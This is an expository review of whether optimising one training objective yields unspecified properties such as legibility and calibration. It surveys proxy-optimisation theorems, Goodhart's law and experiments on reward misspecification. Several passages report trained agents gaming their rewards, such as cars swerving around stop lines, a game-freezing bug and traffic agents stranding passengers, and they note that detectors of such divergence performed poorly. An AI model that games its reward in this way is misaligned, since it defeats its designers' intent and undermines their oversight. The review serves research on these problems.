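# Whether optimising one specified objective yields other desirable properties in learned systems

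## The question and the ideas it needs

Engineers usually train a machine-learning system to do one measurable thing well, such as winning a game, reaching a place or giving the right answer. The people who use the system or are affected by it want more from it, and much of what they want is never specified in training. The question is when optimising the specified objective also produces these other properties, when it doesn't, and why.

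In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) train simulated cars with a reward that gives one point for reaching the destination, subtracts one for hitting something or leaving the road, and gives nothing for anything else. They note that an agent trained this way may well learn to get there backwards, sideways or on the wrong side of the road. The reversing car is their illustration, and they did not measure one. But the reward allows it, since a car that reverses the whole way without hitting anything or leaving the road earns the same point as one that drives forwards.

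### What training does to a system

An objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, give one for simulated traffic that fits on a line:

R = 1.0·G − 0.75·C − 0.75·O

G is 1 when the car comes within two metres of its goal and 0 otherwise. C and O work the same way for collisions and for leaving the road. At each time step (a tenth of a second), a small neural network takes the car's surroundings as input and assigns a probability to each of 91 combinations of acceleration and steering. The simulator samples one combination from those probabilities and applies it. At first the choices are random and the cars crash often. After each batch of driving, the training algorithm adjusts the network's roughly 50,000 internal numbers so that actions that led to more reward than expected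 become more likely. After about a billion steps, the cars follow smooth paths to their goals. Training by trial and reward is called reinforcement learning (RL). Copies of one network drive all the cars, so this is self-play, a form of RL in which an agent's partners or opponents are copies of itself.

Language models usually first learn to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of human writing, where the objective is to reduce prediction error. Many then go through RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check of the final answer determines the reward. The text the model writes before that answer is its chain of thought, which is not scored separately when only the answer is checked.

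In each case, training adjusts the system only to improve its score on the objective. If two ways of driving earn the same R, R does not favour one over the other.

### What people want besides the score

A side property is one that people want in a system but that the objective does not mention. One example is legibility, which is how easily a person or a weaker model can follow the system's reasoning, actions or output. Another is social fit, which is how well the system's conduct works with the habits and conventions of the people around it. The reversing car lacks social fit, whatever its safety record. Side properties also include aesthetic qualities, which people judge by taste or craft, such as the elegance of a proof or the naturalness of a walk.

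Terminology varies between fields. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) reserves "legibility" for behaviour that shows an observer the agent's goal, and uses "explicability" for behaviour that matches what the observer expects. A broader sense of legibility is more useful here because it also covers written reasoning and finished work.

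Designers often leave desirable properties out of the objective because nobody knows how to specify them. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives the example of a hiring algorithm that should serve productivity, ethics and the law at once, although ethics and legality typically can't be optimised directly. Even a simple driving rule can be hard to specify. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, wanted simulated cars to give way at stop lines but had not yet found a general algorithm for deciding whether a car had done so. When designers can write the extra terms, they still have to tune each one. It would therefore be useful if some of these properties emerged without being specified.

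### The hope and the doubt before machine learning

Architects had a slogan for the hope, and Louis Sullivan gave it its famous wording in *The Tall Office Building Artistically Considered*, a magazine essay of March 1896: "form ever follows function. This is the law." O'Reilly's *Form Follows Function*, an entry from the handbook *Universal Principles of Design*, distinguishes two readings. As a description of beauty, the slogan means that beauty results from purity of function and the absence of ornament. As a prescription, it means that designers should put function first and looks second. A designer can follow the prescription without expecting it to produce beauty. Only the description is a claim that evidence could support or refute, and it is the one that resembles the hope about trained systems. Sullivan uses both readings. He presents the law as governing everything organic and inorganic,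 which would make it a law of nature that nobody could violate, but then asks whether architects should go on violating it daily.

The classic statement of this doubt comes from management research. Steven Kerr's *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1975, updated 1995) starts from the premise that most organisms find out what earns rewards and then do it, or pretend to, often to the near exclusion of everything else. For example, society hopes that professors will teach well, but universities reward them almost entirely for research. Because their hours are limited, teaching suffers. Two of the causes Kerr lists also apply easily to machines: a fascination with simple, countable standards, and an overemphasis on the parts of a job that are easy to see.

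Boettger and Greer (1994) criticise Kerr in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, arguing that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a seemingly inconsistent reward can then be the wise choice. Their argument defends managers who reward one behaviour while hoping for another, but it does not show that the unrewarded behaviour will occur.

### A bad measure and a missing one

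Kerr's examples mix two different situations. In one, an insurance company wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately, and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid customers complained but overpaid customers mostly kept quiet, so new clerks soon learned the informal rule of paying when in doubt. This count was a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants, and it was a poor one. Researchers use the term specification gaming for cases where a system scores well on the objective as written but defeats its purpose.

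The professors' case is different because a publication record may be a fair measure of research but doesn't cover teaching.

Both situations can occur in a single system. Sisask and colleagues penalised their cars for crossing a stop line when the light was red. Some cars learned to swing into the oncoming lane, where the line did not reach, so the penalty was a poor proxy for obeying the light. The same cars received no reward or penalty for giving way at a stop line.

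A proxy can be poor even when the model does nothing that looks like cheating. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. This matched the hospital records, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. Using the model to decide who needs care first would have been dangerous, because it would have taken away the treatment that kept their risk down.

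One way to tell the situations apart is to imagine a perfect score. If the insurer's complaint count fell to zero and the company was still losing money on overpaid claims, the measure was bad. If a car reached every destination without a scratch and other drivers still hated sharing the road with it, the measure was sound but incomplete. The classification depends on how one defines the function, since the reversing car fully satisfies "arrive safely" but arguably not "drive". The distinction still affects how much a piece of evidence is worth. A long list of gamed proxies is good evidence that designers write bad measures, but much weaker evidence about what happens to elegance or readability under a sound but incomplete measure.

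### How an unstated property can arise

Sometimes a system can get the best score only by acquiring a desirable property that the objective doesn't specify. A courier paid only for parcels delivered on time has to learn the streets, though the contract doesn't mention them. Kerr gives another example, which he admits is somewhat oversimplified. American soldiers in both the Second World War and Vietnam wanted to go home. In the Second World War they went home when the war was won, so obeying orders served their own purpose. In Vietnam a soldier went home when his tour of duty ended, whether or not anyone was winning, so he no longer had that reason to obey.

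Among learned systems, those that play games most readily gain other desirable properties from a single objective. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues note that in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, rewarding only wins is enough for self-play to produce strong play against arbitrary opponents. Sound defence in chess needs no separate reward, because a player without it loses.

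The same pressure can also produce unwanted behaviour. RL typically multiplies a reward t steps in the future by γᵗ, with γ a little below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.67 after 40 steps and about 0.45 after 80. An objective with no term for speed therefore still favours reaching the goal sooner, whereas a human driver, as the same paper points out, wants to arrive on time rather than as early as possible. *SPACeR* (2025), another paper on simulated driving, lists unnatural acceleration towards the goal among the behaviours that such task rewards often lead to.

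When several solutions score equally well, the learning method may tend towards one of them. This tendency is its inductive bias. People have one too. Someone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 will answer 10, although endless other rules fit those four numbers. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the pessimist concedes that a bias towards short programs can have a similar effect. The shortest program that does modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of clock faces) correctly on every input up to some enormous number would probably stay correct beyond it, even though a vast number of other programs fit the same inputs and then go wrong. The optimist adds that neural networks are thought to generalise because they, too, tend towards simple functions.

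A simple solution isn't necessarily a desirable one, as another example in the dialogue shows. Breeders who selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop got aggressive hens that made their neighbours less productive. Bullying may have been the simplest change that let a hen lay more eggs than the others.

A system may also have had a desirable property before it was trained on the objective. A firm that checks only the accuracy of a translator's work may also get good manners, which the translator learned in childhood. A language model that enters RLVR already writes grammatical English, which it learned from human text. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, rely on inheritance deliberately. They reward only reaching the goal and penalise straying from half an hour of recorded human driving,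 so that safe distances and the rules of the road can come from the recordings instead of the reward.

It is easy to credit an objective for a property that the system inherited. Kerr grants that some employees will care about doing their job well without being rewarded for it, but says that the rewarder in such cases "is only a fortunate bystander". The remark applies to a good deal of the enthusiasm about what RL has "taught" language models. An objective that did not produce a property also may not preserve it.

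If the score does not require a property, the learning method does not favour it and the data did not contain it, chance determines whether it appears. This is possible when many different solutions reach the same score, a condition that D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. For example, Britain drives on the left and France on the right, and both arrangements work. Cornelisse and Vinitsky observe that cars in self-play have no prior reason to prefer either side. Avoiding head-on crashes requires some shared convention, so the score can require one, but it cannot ensure that this is the convention of the country where the car will drive.

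Legibility can depend on an equally arbitrary choice. Sreedharan and colleagues imagine an office robot delivering coffee while a manager watches, thinking it may be carrying either coffee or mail. One efficient route is consistent with both errands, so watching the robot doesn't help the manager tell which it is doing. Another route, just as efficient for delivering coffee, reveals the errand. A reward for a short trip would be the same for both routes.

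### Why the kind of evidence matters

Asking whether optimising one objective yields another property could mean asking whether it can, whether it usually does, or whether it must. One good example shows that it can, and one counterexample shows that it need not. Neither is much evidence about whether it usually does, which matters most in practice.

Lipton notes that the common measures of a predictive model use only its predictions and the correct answers, so they cannot distinguish two models that differ only in other ways. Finding a property in a finished system doesn't show why it is there. The objective may have required it, the learning method may have favoured it, the system may have inherited it, or it may have arisen by chance, and these cases can look the same from outside. Sisask and colleagues watched their cars negotiate junctions without colliding, which might look like obedience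 to the stop lines, but almost nothing changed when they hid the lines from the cars.

A proof can establish that optimising an objective must yield a property, but only under the proof's assumptions, and often only for a system that has reached the best possible score, which real training may never do. A training experiment can change the objective while holding the data and the starting model fixed. This separates the effects of the objective from properties inherited from the data or the starting model, at least in the settings tested. Comparisons of finished models cover the systems people use, but those systems differ in data, size and training all at once. For properties such as elegance, expert judgement may be the only measure available, and then it matters who chose the examples the experts saw. Records of failures prove that a failure is possible, but they seldom include how many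 systems trained in the same way had no notable failures.

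## Proofs about what happens to the things an objective leaves out

The best-known proofs on this question set out conditions under which optimising an objective uses up whatever it omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) gives one simple enough to work through by hand. Its proxy is incomplete but otherwise accurate, like the publication records in Kerr's essay.

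### A world with a budget

A person wants a robot to improve the world. A list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), describes the state of the world, each measuring one attribute the person values. The person's true utility, U(s), rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same.

A cost function C(s) represents the limit on resources. It increases with every attribute, and a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0. A robot that has used up its resources can therefore raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

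The person can't write down all of U, so they give the robot a proxy that counts only J of the L attributes and increases with each of those. The robot changes the state gradually, passes only through feasible states, and in the long run brings the proxy to its highest feasible value. These are the only assumptions about the path it takes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designer puts only revenue and engagement into the proxy. Suppose these two start at 1 each and diversity and well-being start at 7 each, for a utility of 16. As resources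 shift evenly towards revenue and engagement, utility first rises to 20, when all four are at 5. If no attribute can fall below zero, optimisation ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.07 each, the other two at zero and utility at 14.1. In the paper's own runs, utility eventually fell below its starting value whichever two attributes the proxy contained.

Their first theorem is that if the state settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor. To see why, suppose legibility is missing from the proxy and is still above its floor in the final state. Lowering it slightly would free some resources, and spending those on an attribute in the proxy would raise the proxy, so the proxy had not reached its maximum.

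A floor may be an acceptable level, so this doesn't yet prove any harm. The main theorem does, under a condition called compactness. Compactness requires that, for every utility level u, the set of states that satisfy the cost constraint and have utility of at least u, ignoring the floors, is closed and bounded. Changing the world far enough in any one direction must then lead to a state that violates the cost constraint or has utility below u. When the condition holds, optimising any such proxy eventually takes utility down to u or below, however low u is, provided that the floor of a missing attribute is low enough. When it fails, a robot can maximise at least one such proxy while utility keeps returning to some fixed level.

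Roughly, the compactness condition holds when returns diminish. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ), the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. Compactness holds if utility and cost are both sums of separate terms, one per attribute; if sensitivity never rises as an attribute grows and eventually approaches zero; and if the marginal cost of each attribute stays above some positive amount.

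### Performance and legibility on a budget of 10

Let s₁ be a system's performance and s₂ its legibility, with s₁ + s₂ ≤ 10. True utility is ln s₁ + ln s₂, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The proxy is s₁ alone. (The example follows the theorem's logic but doesn't meet every assumption, because the theorem defines utility for all real numbers and logarithms exist only for positive ones.) The table gives utility at four points, along with the simpler sum s₁ + s₂.

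| Performance, legibility | ln s₁ + ln s₂ | s₁ + s₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 1.39 | 4 |
| 8, 2 | 2.77 | 10 |
| 9, 1 | 2.20 | 10 |
| 9.9, 0.1 | −0.01 | 10 |

Training starts at (2, 2) with most of the budget unused. Performance can quadruple with no loss of legibility, which doubles utility. Someone who watched only this stage would reasonably conclude that legibility is safe. From (8, 2) onwards, every gain in performance requires giving up some legibility. Raising performance by a tenth, from 9 to 9.9, leaves utility well below where it started. As legibility approaches zero, utility falls without limit. This order assumes that the robot wastes nothing, since the proxy itself would allow it to discard legibility at the start.

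Now let utility be s₁ + s₂, so that a unit of performance always makes up for a lost unit of legibility. Utility reaches 10 when the budget runs out and stays there. Compactness fails because one can trade legibility for performance along the line s₁ + s₂ = 10 forever without lowering utility. Legibility still ends at its minimum, since the first theorem doesn't depend on U.

That makes the first theorem more important for side properties, although the second gets most of the attention. Whether legibility survives complete optimisation depends on how many resources it uses and whether a high score requires it. U determines only whether the loss of legibility outweighs the gains from optimisation.

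Suppose finally that performance depends on legibility, for example because the system works from its own notes, and can't exceed four times its legibility. Optimisation then stops at (8, 2), the point of highest possible performance, which is also where utility peaked on the earlier route. If performance can't exceed legibility at all, optimisation stops at (5, 5), with a utility of 3.22, the highest the budget allows. Neither theorem covers these cases, because both assume that lowering an attribute always frees resources for the others, and here lowering legibility also lowers the maximum possible performance.

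However, a property is protected only to the extent that it is needed. Under the four-to-one rule, a system that began at (5, 5) would still move to (8, 2), losing three units of legibility and some utility. The model also excludes properties that require no resources, such as the legibility of the coffee robot's route. Optimising for a short trip neither uses up nor protects that kind of legibility.

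### Remedies within the model

One remedy is to keep the missing attributes fixed. If legibility must stay at 2 while the robot maximises performance, the robot stops at (8, 2) and every gain in the proxy is a real gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that it is hard to stop a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. Cornelisse and Vinitsky use a roughly similar method in practice. They penalise straying from recorded human driving, which limits many kinds of change without listing them.

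Another remedy is to keep changing the proxy. This doesn't help without further assumptions, because a robot could ruin legibility for a tiny gain in performance as soon as it starts, so a designer who plans for the worst case should switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers a missing attribute only when that helps raise one in the proxy. The designer puts the most sensitive attributes into the proxy, runs the robot briefly, and then recalculates the sensitivities. In the budget example, these are 1/s₁ and 1/s₂. At (8, 2) they are 0.125 and 0.5, so a unit of budget now does four times as much good when spent on legibility, which should become the proxy. The robot then moves resources back, and the designer should stop it at (5, 5), where the two sensitivities are equal.

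Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also combine the remedies by including the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy at each step and keeping everything else fixed. They prove that this converges to the best feasible state if utility is concave (returns diminish) and the cost function is convex (each further increase in an attribute uses at least as many resources as the last).

### Neth's objection

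Neth's philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization* studies the same model. It reconstructs the case against proxies from two premises: maximising the proxy drives every missing attribute to its floor, and it is bad for all the missing attributes to be at their floors. The conclusion is that maximising the proxy is bad. Neth accepts the first premise, which is the first theorem, and defends the conclusion, but rejects the model's central condition, compactness, as a reason to believe the second premise.

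Compactness is too weak a condition because it doesn't imply that optimising a proxy makes things worse overall. In Neth's example, x is happiness, y is beauty, and utility is x + y. The feasible states satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither x nor y can go below zero. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is happiness alone, and optimising it leads to a state near (4.25, 0). Compactness holds whatever the starting point, but utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if the start is (3, 3) and rises from 4 to 4.25 if it is (2, 2).

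The budget example behaves similarly. If legibility can't fall below b, optimisation ends at (10 − b, b). This is worse than the start at (2, 2) only when b(10 − b) < 4, which means b is below about 0.42. With b = 0.5, the system ends up slightly better than it began, although it has lost most of its legibility.

Compactness is also too strong, because it rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. Neth points out that a bounded function can rank states in the same order and produce the same failure. For instance, multiplying performance by legibility ranks positive states exactly as the sum of their logarithms does. The products for the four states in the table are 4, 16, 9 and 0.99, so utility rises and falls as before but never goes below zero. The scale used for utility therefore affects whether optimisation lowers utility without limit, but not whether it eventually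 makes things worse.

Neth proposes two replacement conditions. Minimal Balance requires that in every feasible state with the highest true utility, some missing attribute is above its floor. A robot that maximises the proxy then misses the best outcome. Actual Balance, which is stronger, requires that some missing attribute is above its floor today, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's state. Complete optimisation of the proxy is then worse than leaving things alone.

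These conditions classify the budget examples correctly. Actual Balance holds at (2, 2) with logarithmic utility and a floor below 0.42. Both conditions fail with additive utility and a floor of zero, because (10, 0) is one of the best states available.

The drawback of the repair is that the argument then depends almost entirely on Actual Balance. Once someone grants that a state with no legibility is worse than the present one, the harm follows almost immediately from the first theorem. Whether they should grant it depends on what the system is for. Someone who only wants to win at chess may accept an engine whose moves nobody can explain, while a hospital might refuse an unreadable diagnosis however accurate it is. People who hope that legibility comes along with performance need to dispute a different premise, one that Neth doesn't challenge. They need to show that performance depends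 on legibility, or at least that giving up legibility doesn't improve performance.

Neth is also sceptical about changing the proxy as conditions change. This method requires designers to measure every attribute and its sensitivity, and if they could do that they would hardly need a proxy. A more modest policy is to stop optimising when things start getting worse. Designers then need only tell whether true utility is rising or falling, but even that is hard when the damage is delayed or has several causes.

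### Goodhart's law

The rise and fall in the budget example is an instance of Goodhart's law, usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin gave the law its later form, Marilyn Strathern popularised it, and for a long time no one stated it formally.

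Some measures remain useful even when heavily optimised, so Goodhart's law is too sweeping if taken literally. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a result that distinguishes these measures from the ones that fail. The result treats the proxy as the true goal plus an error, and concerns only outcomes with very high proxy scores. If extreme errors are rare compared with extreme values of the goal, a very high score still mostly reflects real success. If extreme errors are more common ("heavy-tailed"), the very highest scores mostly reflect error, and further optimisation becomes useless. If the tails are heavier still, the expected value of the goal falls as the proxy rises.

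Designers often penalise a system for moving away from a trusted reference policy (a policy is a rule for choosing actions), and they often measure the distance with KL divergence. This safeguard is also weaker when rewards are heavy-tailed. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* cites a proof that, in this case, some policy always combines an enormous proxy reward with a small penalty and a low true reward.

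In the budget example, performance and utility diverge because performance and legibility use the same resource. The example involves no random error, so measuring performance more precisely would not change the result.

### Proxies that can never mislead

A designer might ask for a stronger guarantee, that improving the proxy can never make the true reward worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, work out when such a guarantee is possible. Write J₁(π) for the expected reward of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) for its expected reward under another. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

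J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

and unhackable if no such pair exists.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone gets a higher proxy score than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable, because the kitchen can never outweigh a difference in the other rooms. Small changes in the rooms' values can make a proxy hackable. Rewarding all three rooms equally is unhackable if they are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable if the kitchen is worth 3, because the kitchen alone is then worth more than the attic and bedroom together.

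An unhackable proxy doesn't ensure that the kitchen gets cleaned. If the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom, a robot that switches from cleaning the attic and kitchen to cleaning the attic and bedroom raises its score from 1 to 2. The owner's total stays at 2, so the guarantee holds, but the kitchen is now dirty. Unhackability ensures only that a higher proxy score doesn't come with a lower total value, so a designer who cares about one particular side property needs a further guarantee.

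The guarantee also fails if the robot may act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, 60% of the time, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 50% of the time. The proxy scores are 0.6 and 0.5, but the true values are 0.6 and 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, very generally, some change in policy raises the expected reward under one reward function and lowers it under another. A policy's expected reward is the sum, over every action in every situation, of the reward for that action times how often the policy takes it, with later steps discounted. Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are those frequencies, and a reward function then corresponds to the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, and at least one policy can be changed slightly in every direction, then some small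 change raises one reward and lowers the other. The only exceptions are when the two functions rank all policies identically or when one of them gives every policy the same expected reward.

So no interesting unhackable proxy exists on any set of policies with that kind of room (mathematically, an open set). This remains true if we consider only policies within some margin of the best proxy score, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. Skalse and colleagues prove that when there are only finitely many policies to choose from, every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a small gap in that proof. The result also requires that the policies' frequencies don't all lie on one straight line. The same paper extends the theorem about open sets to agents that plan with an imperfect model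 of the world, and finds that for them even a finite set of policies doesn't guarantee such a partner.

Skalse and colleagues cautiously suggest that a reward for a narrow task can't be a safe stand-in for broad human values. Their definition is very strict, though, as they acknowledge. It counts a pair of policies as a problem even if training would never come near either of them. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change but left the plates dirty would have a low proxy reward and a high true one, so the possibility of such a robot is enough to make a reward for clean plates hackable. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

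This theorem also may not apply to real networks. The simulated drivers' network, for instance, can encounter far more distinct situations than it has adjustable numbers, so it can't represent every possible policy, and the policies it can represent need not contain an open set. Skalse and colleagues show that only some infinite policy sets without an open set allow unhackable proxies, and they leave the general question unresolved.

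A less strict definition compares the end of optimisation with its beginning. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives Laidlaw and colleagues' version, which applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. This definition is similar to Actual Balance, and it is probably closer to what a developer wants to know before training a model further.

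### An early test

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested experimentally whether stronger optimisation makes a proxy reward and the true reward diverge. They used simulations of highway traffic, pandemic policy and insulin treatment, along with the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxies, trained agents on each, and also scored them on the true reward. They mainly varied network size, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, but also varied training length, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations.

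Larger networks typically earned more proxy reward, but in five of the nine cases they earned less true reward. In four of those five, true reward dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size. In the clearest example, on traffic, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small networks let the cars they controlled merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the cars they controlled on the ramp, leaving their passengers stuck. This raised the average speed because most cars were already on the highway.

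Speed was just a bad measure of commuting time, but in two other cases the proxy left out something of value, which brings them closer to the budget model. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy included public health and the economy but omitted political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before there were many visible signs of infection, and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. They did well on health and the economy, but worse once Pan and colleagues included political cost. In the insulin simulation, the proxy included medical risk but omitted expense. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin, and the treatment cost more even after allowing for the emergency visits it avoided.

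Riverraid was a counterexample. One proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which are worth points, so the score rose even though the proxy did not reward it. This resembles the version of the budget example in which performance requires legibility. Some agents, however, found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, which let them survive without making progress.

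The other variables mostly showed the same pattern. In Riverraid, with a proxy that underweighted smooth flying, the proxy and true rewards both rose early in training, and then the true reward fell. More precise control in traffic lowered the true reward but barely changed the proxy reward. More infection testing in the pandemic simulation had a similar but smaller effect.

Pan and colleagues also found that most of the failures did not come from obviously poor proxies. Across 30 runs of a given agent, proxy and true reward usually had a clear positive correlation, even where optimising the proxy did damage. A designer who finds that a proxy correlates with the real goal therefore cannot rule out damage from optimising it hard. The researchers also could not reliably detect the damage from the agents' behaviour. They tried several methods that measure how far an agent's actions depart from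 those of a trusted agent, and each scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing gives 50%.

Pan and colleagues built the proxies to be flawed, so five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often this happens in practice. Only three cases are relevant to side properties. In two, the proxy omitted a cost and the omission hurt. In the third, Riverraid, the unrewarded score improved.

Later work found the same curve in language models. In a study summarised in *The Veto Variable* (2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) trained against a reward model, a network that predicts human judgements. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising while the true score peaked and then fell. The "true" score came from another reward model that stood in for people, so the result shows how two learned measures diverge, which is only indirect evidence of how a measure diverges from human opinion.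 *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar sequence in which high proxy reward goes with real quality early in training, but the system later reaches kinds of output on which the proxy is unreliable and superficial features dominate the score. Most of this later evidence concerns bad measures rather than incomplete ones.

### From the proofs to trained systems

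The proofs show that optimising a system thoroughly for one thing does not guarantee that it will turn out well in other respects. The budget example is one counterexample. The proofs also replace a vague worry with questions that an experimenter can answer. Does the side property use anything that a high score also depends on, such as time, computing power or the limited capacity of a network? Is any of that resource idle? Would the score fall if the property disappeared?

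Mathematics can't settle these questions. Plain wording might make a chain of thought longer and therefore slower to produce, or it might help the model keep track of its work. These possibilities correspond to opposite versions of the budget example, and the balance between them could change as a model improves.

The theorem about floors also gives no rate of approach, and real training may stop long before the budget runs out. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, in its model, a sufficiently capable agent causes catastrophe unless its proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But it also proves that, for any amount of information, some proxy leads to better results than today's if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. A proof of eventual disaster is therefore compatible with years of improvement, but it doesn't establish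 when the improvement will end.

The proofs' largest omission is the learning method. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell allow their robot to take any feasible route, and Skalse and colleagues assume nothing about the order in which training visits policies. This makes their results general, but they don't account for inductive bias or inheritance, two of the ways a side property can arise or survive. If training only slightly changes a language model that starts out writing readable English, its output may stay readable even though some model with unreadable output would score a little higher.

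Proofs can also support the view that optimising one objective yields other desirable properties, when the score can't reach its best value without them. The standard example is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

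## Proofs that an unstated property follows: calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they give a 30% chance of rain, on about 80% of the days when they give 80%, and so on. Formally, a predictor f gives each case x a probability f(x) that some event will happen. Let y be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The predictor is perfectly calibrated if E[y | f(x) = v] = v for every probability v that it uses.

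Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. People who act on a forecast still need it to be calibrated, for example to decide when a doctor should check a machine's diagnosis.

### Objectives that favour true probabilities

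Training a predictor usually means lowering a loss, a penalty for each wrong or partly wrong prediction. The most common is log loss. If the model assigns probability v to an event, the loss is −ln v when the event happens and −ln(1 − v) when it doesn't. This formula scores each prediction separately and has no term for frequencies across many predictions.

Suppose a model outputs 0.8 for a set of cases in which the event happens 60% of the time. Its average log loss is 0.6 × (−ln 0.8) + 0.4 × (−ln 0.2), or 0.778. Changing the output to 0.6 would cut the loss to 0.673, and no other number would do better.

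A loss is proper if predicting the true probability always gives the lowest expected loss. Squared loss, (y − v)², is also proper, and here the same correction lowers it from 0.28 to 0.24. Absolute error, |y − v|, is not proper, because its average in this example is 0.6 − 0.2v, which is lowest at v = 1. A model trained on absolute error would therefore learn to output a probability of 1 for an event that fails to happen 40% of the time.

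In the budget example, giving up legibility freed resources that raised the score. Under a proper loss, miscalibration only makes the score worse.

### Corrections that training can make

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can have the lowest proper loss of any model in its class and still be badly miscalibrated. Many practitioners believe that minimising a proper loss produces calibrated models. The usual argument is that the true probabilities have the lowest loss and are calibrated, but real models rarely get near them.

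In the counterexample, x is spread evenly between −3 and 1 when the event doesn't happen and between −1 and 3 when it does, and the two outcomes are equally common. The true probability is 0.5 when x is between −1 and 1, and outside that range x determines the outcome. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve. The best such curve gives about 0.8 at x = 0.95, where the event happens half the time, and about 0.83 at x = 1.1, where it always happens. A constant output of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, and logistic regression can represent it, but its loss is higher, so minimising the loss moves the model away from calibration.

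Błasiok and colleagues therefore ask whether someone could lower the loss by correcting the output alone, such as by replacing every 0.8 with 0.6, without looking at x again. They prove that, for any strictly proper loss (one that only the true probability minimises), a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such correction lowers its average loss. This is because the average loss over all cases given the same output is lowest only when that output equals the frequency of the event among them.

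A network can't be expected to make arbitrarily jagged corrections, so the main theorem allows only gradual ones, in which the size of the adjustment changes no faster than the output itself. Let the gap be the largest reduction in average squared loss that a gradual correction can achieve. Let smCE, the smooth calibration error, be the largest possible average of (y − f(x))·η(f(x)), where η can be any equally gradual function with values between −1 and 1. Then

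smCE² ≤ gap ≤ 2·smCE

For a model that always outputs 0.8 when the frequency is 0.6, the smooth calibration error is 0.2 and the gap is its square, 0.04. Because the gap can be as small as the square of the error, a gap of 0.0001 allows a calibration error of up to 0.01. Błasiok and colleagues prove a similar result for log loss.

The theorem applies even to predictors that are far from the best possible, as long as no simple correction would lower their loss further. It doesn't prove that training reaches this point. Błasiok and colleagues think that good modern networks come close, because a few extra layers can represent any gradual correction, and a well-trained network should already have made such an easy improvement. This argument doesn't cover logistic regression, which can't add layers. They also prove calibration for an idealised method that finds the lowest possible sum of loss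 and a complexity penalty, provided the corrections are available and add little complexity. It is only a conjecture that ordinary training resembles this method.

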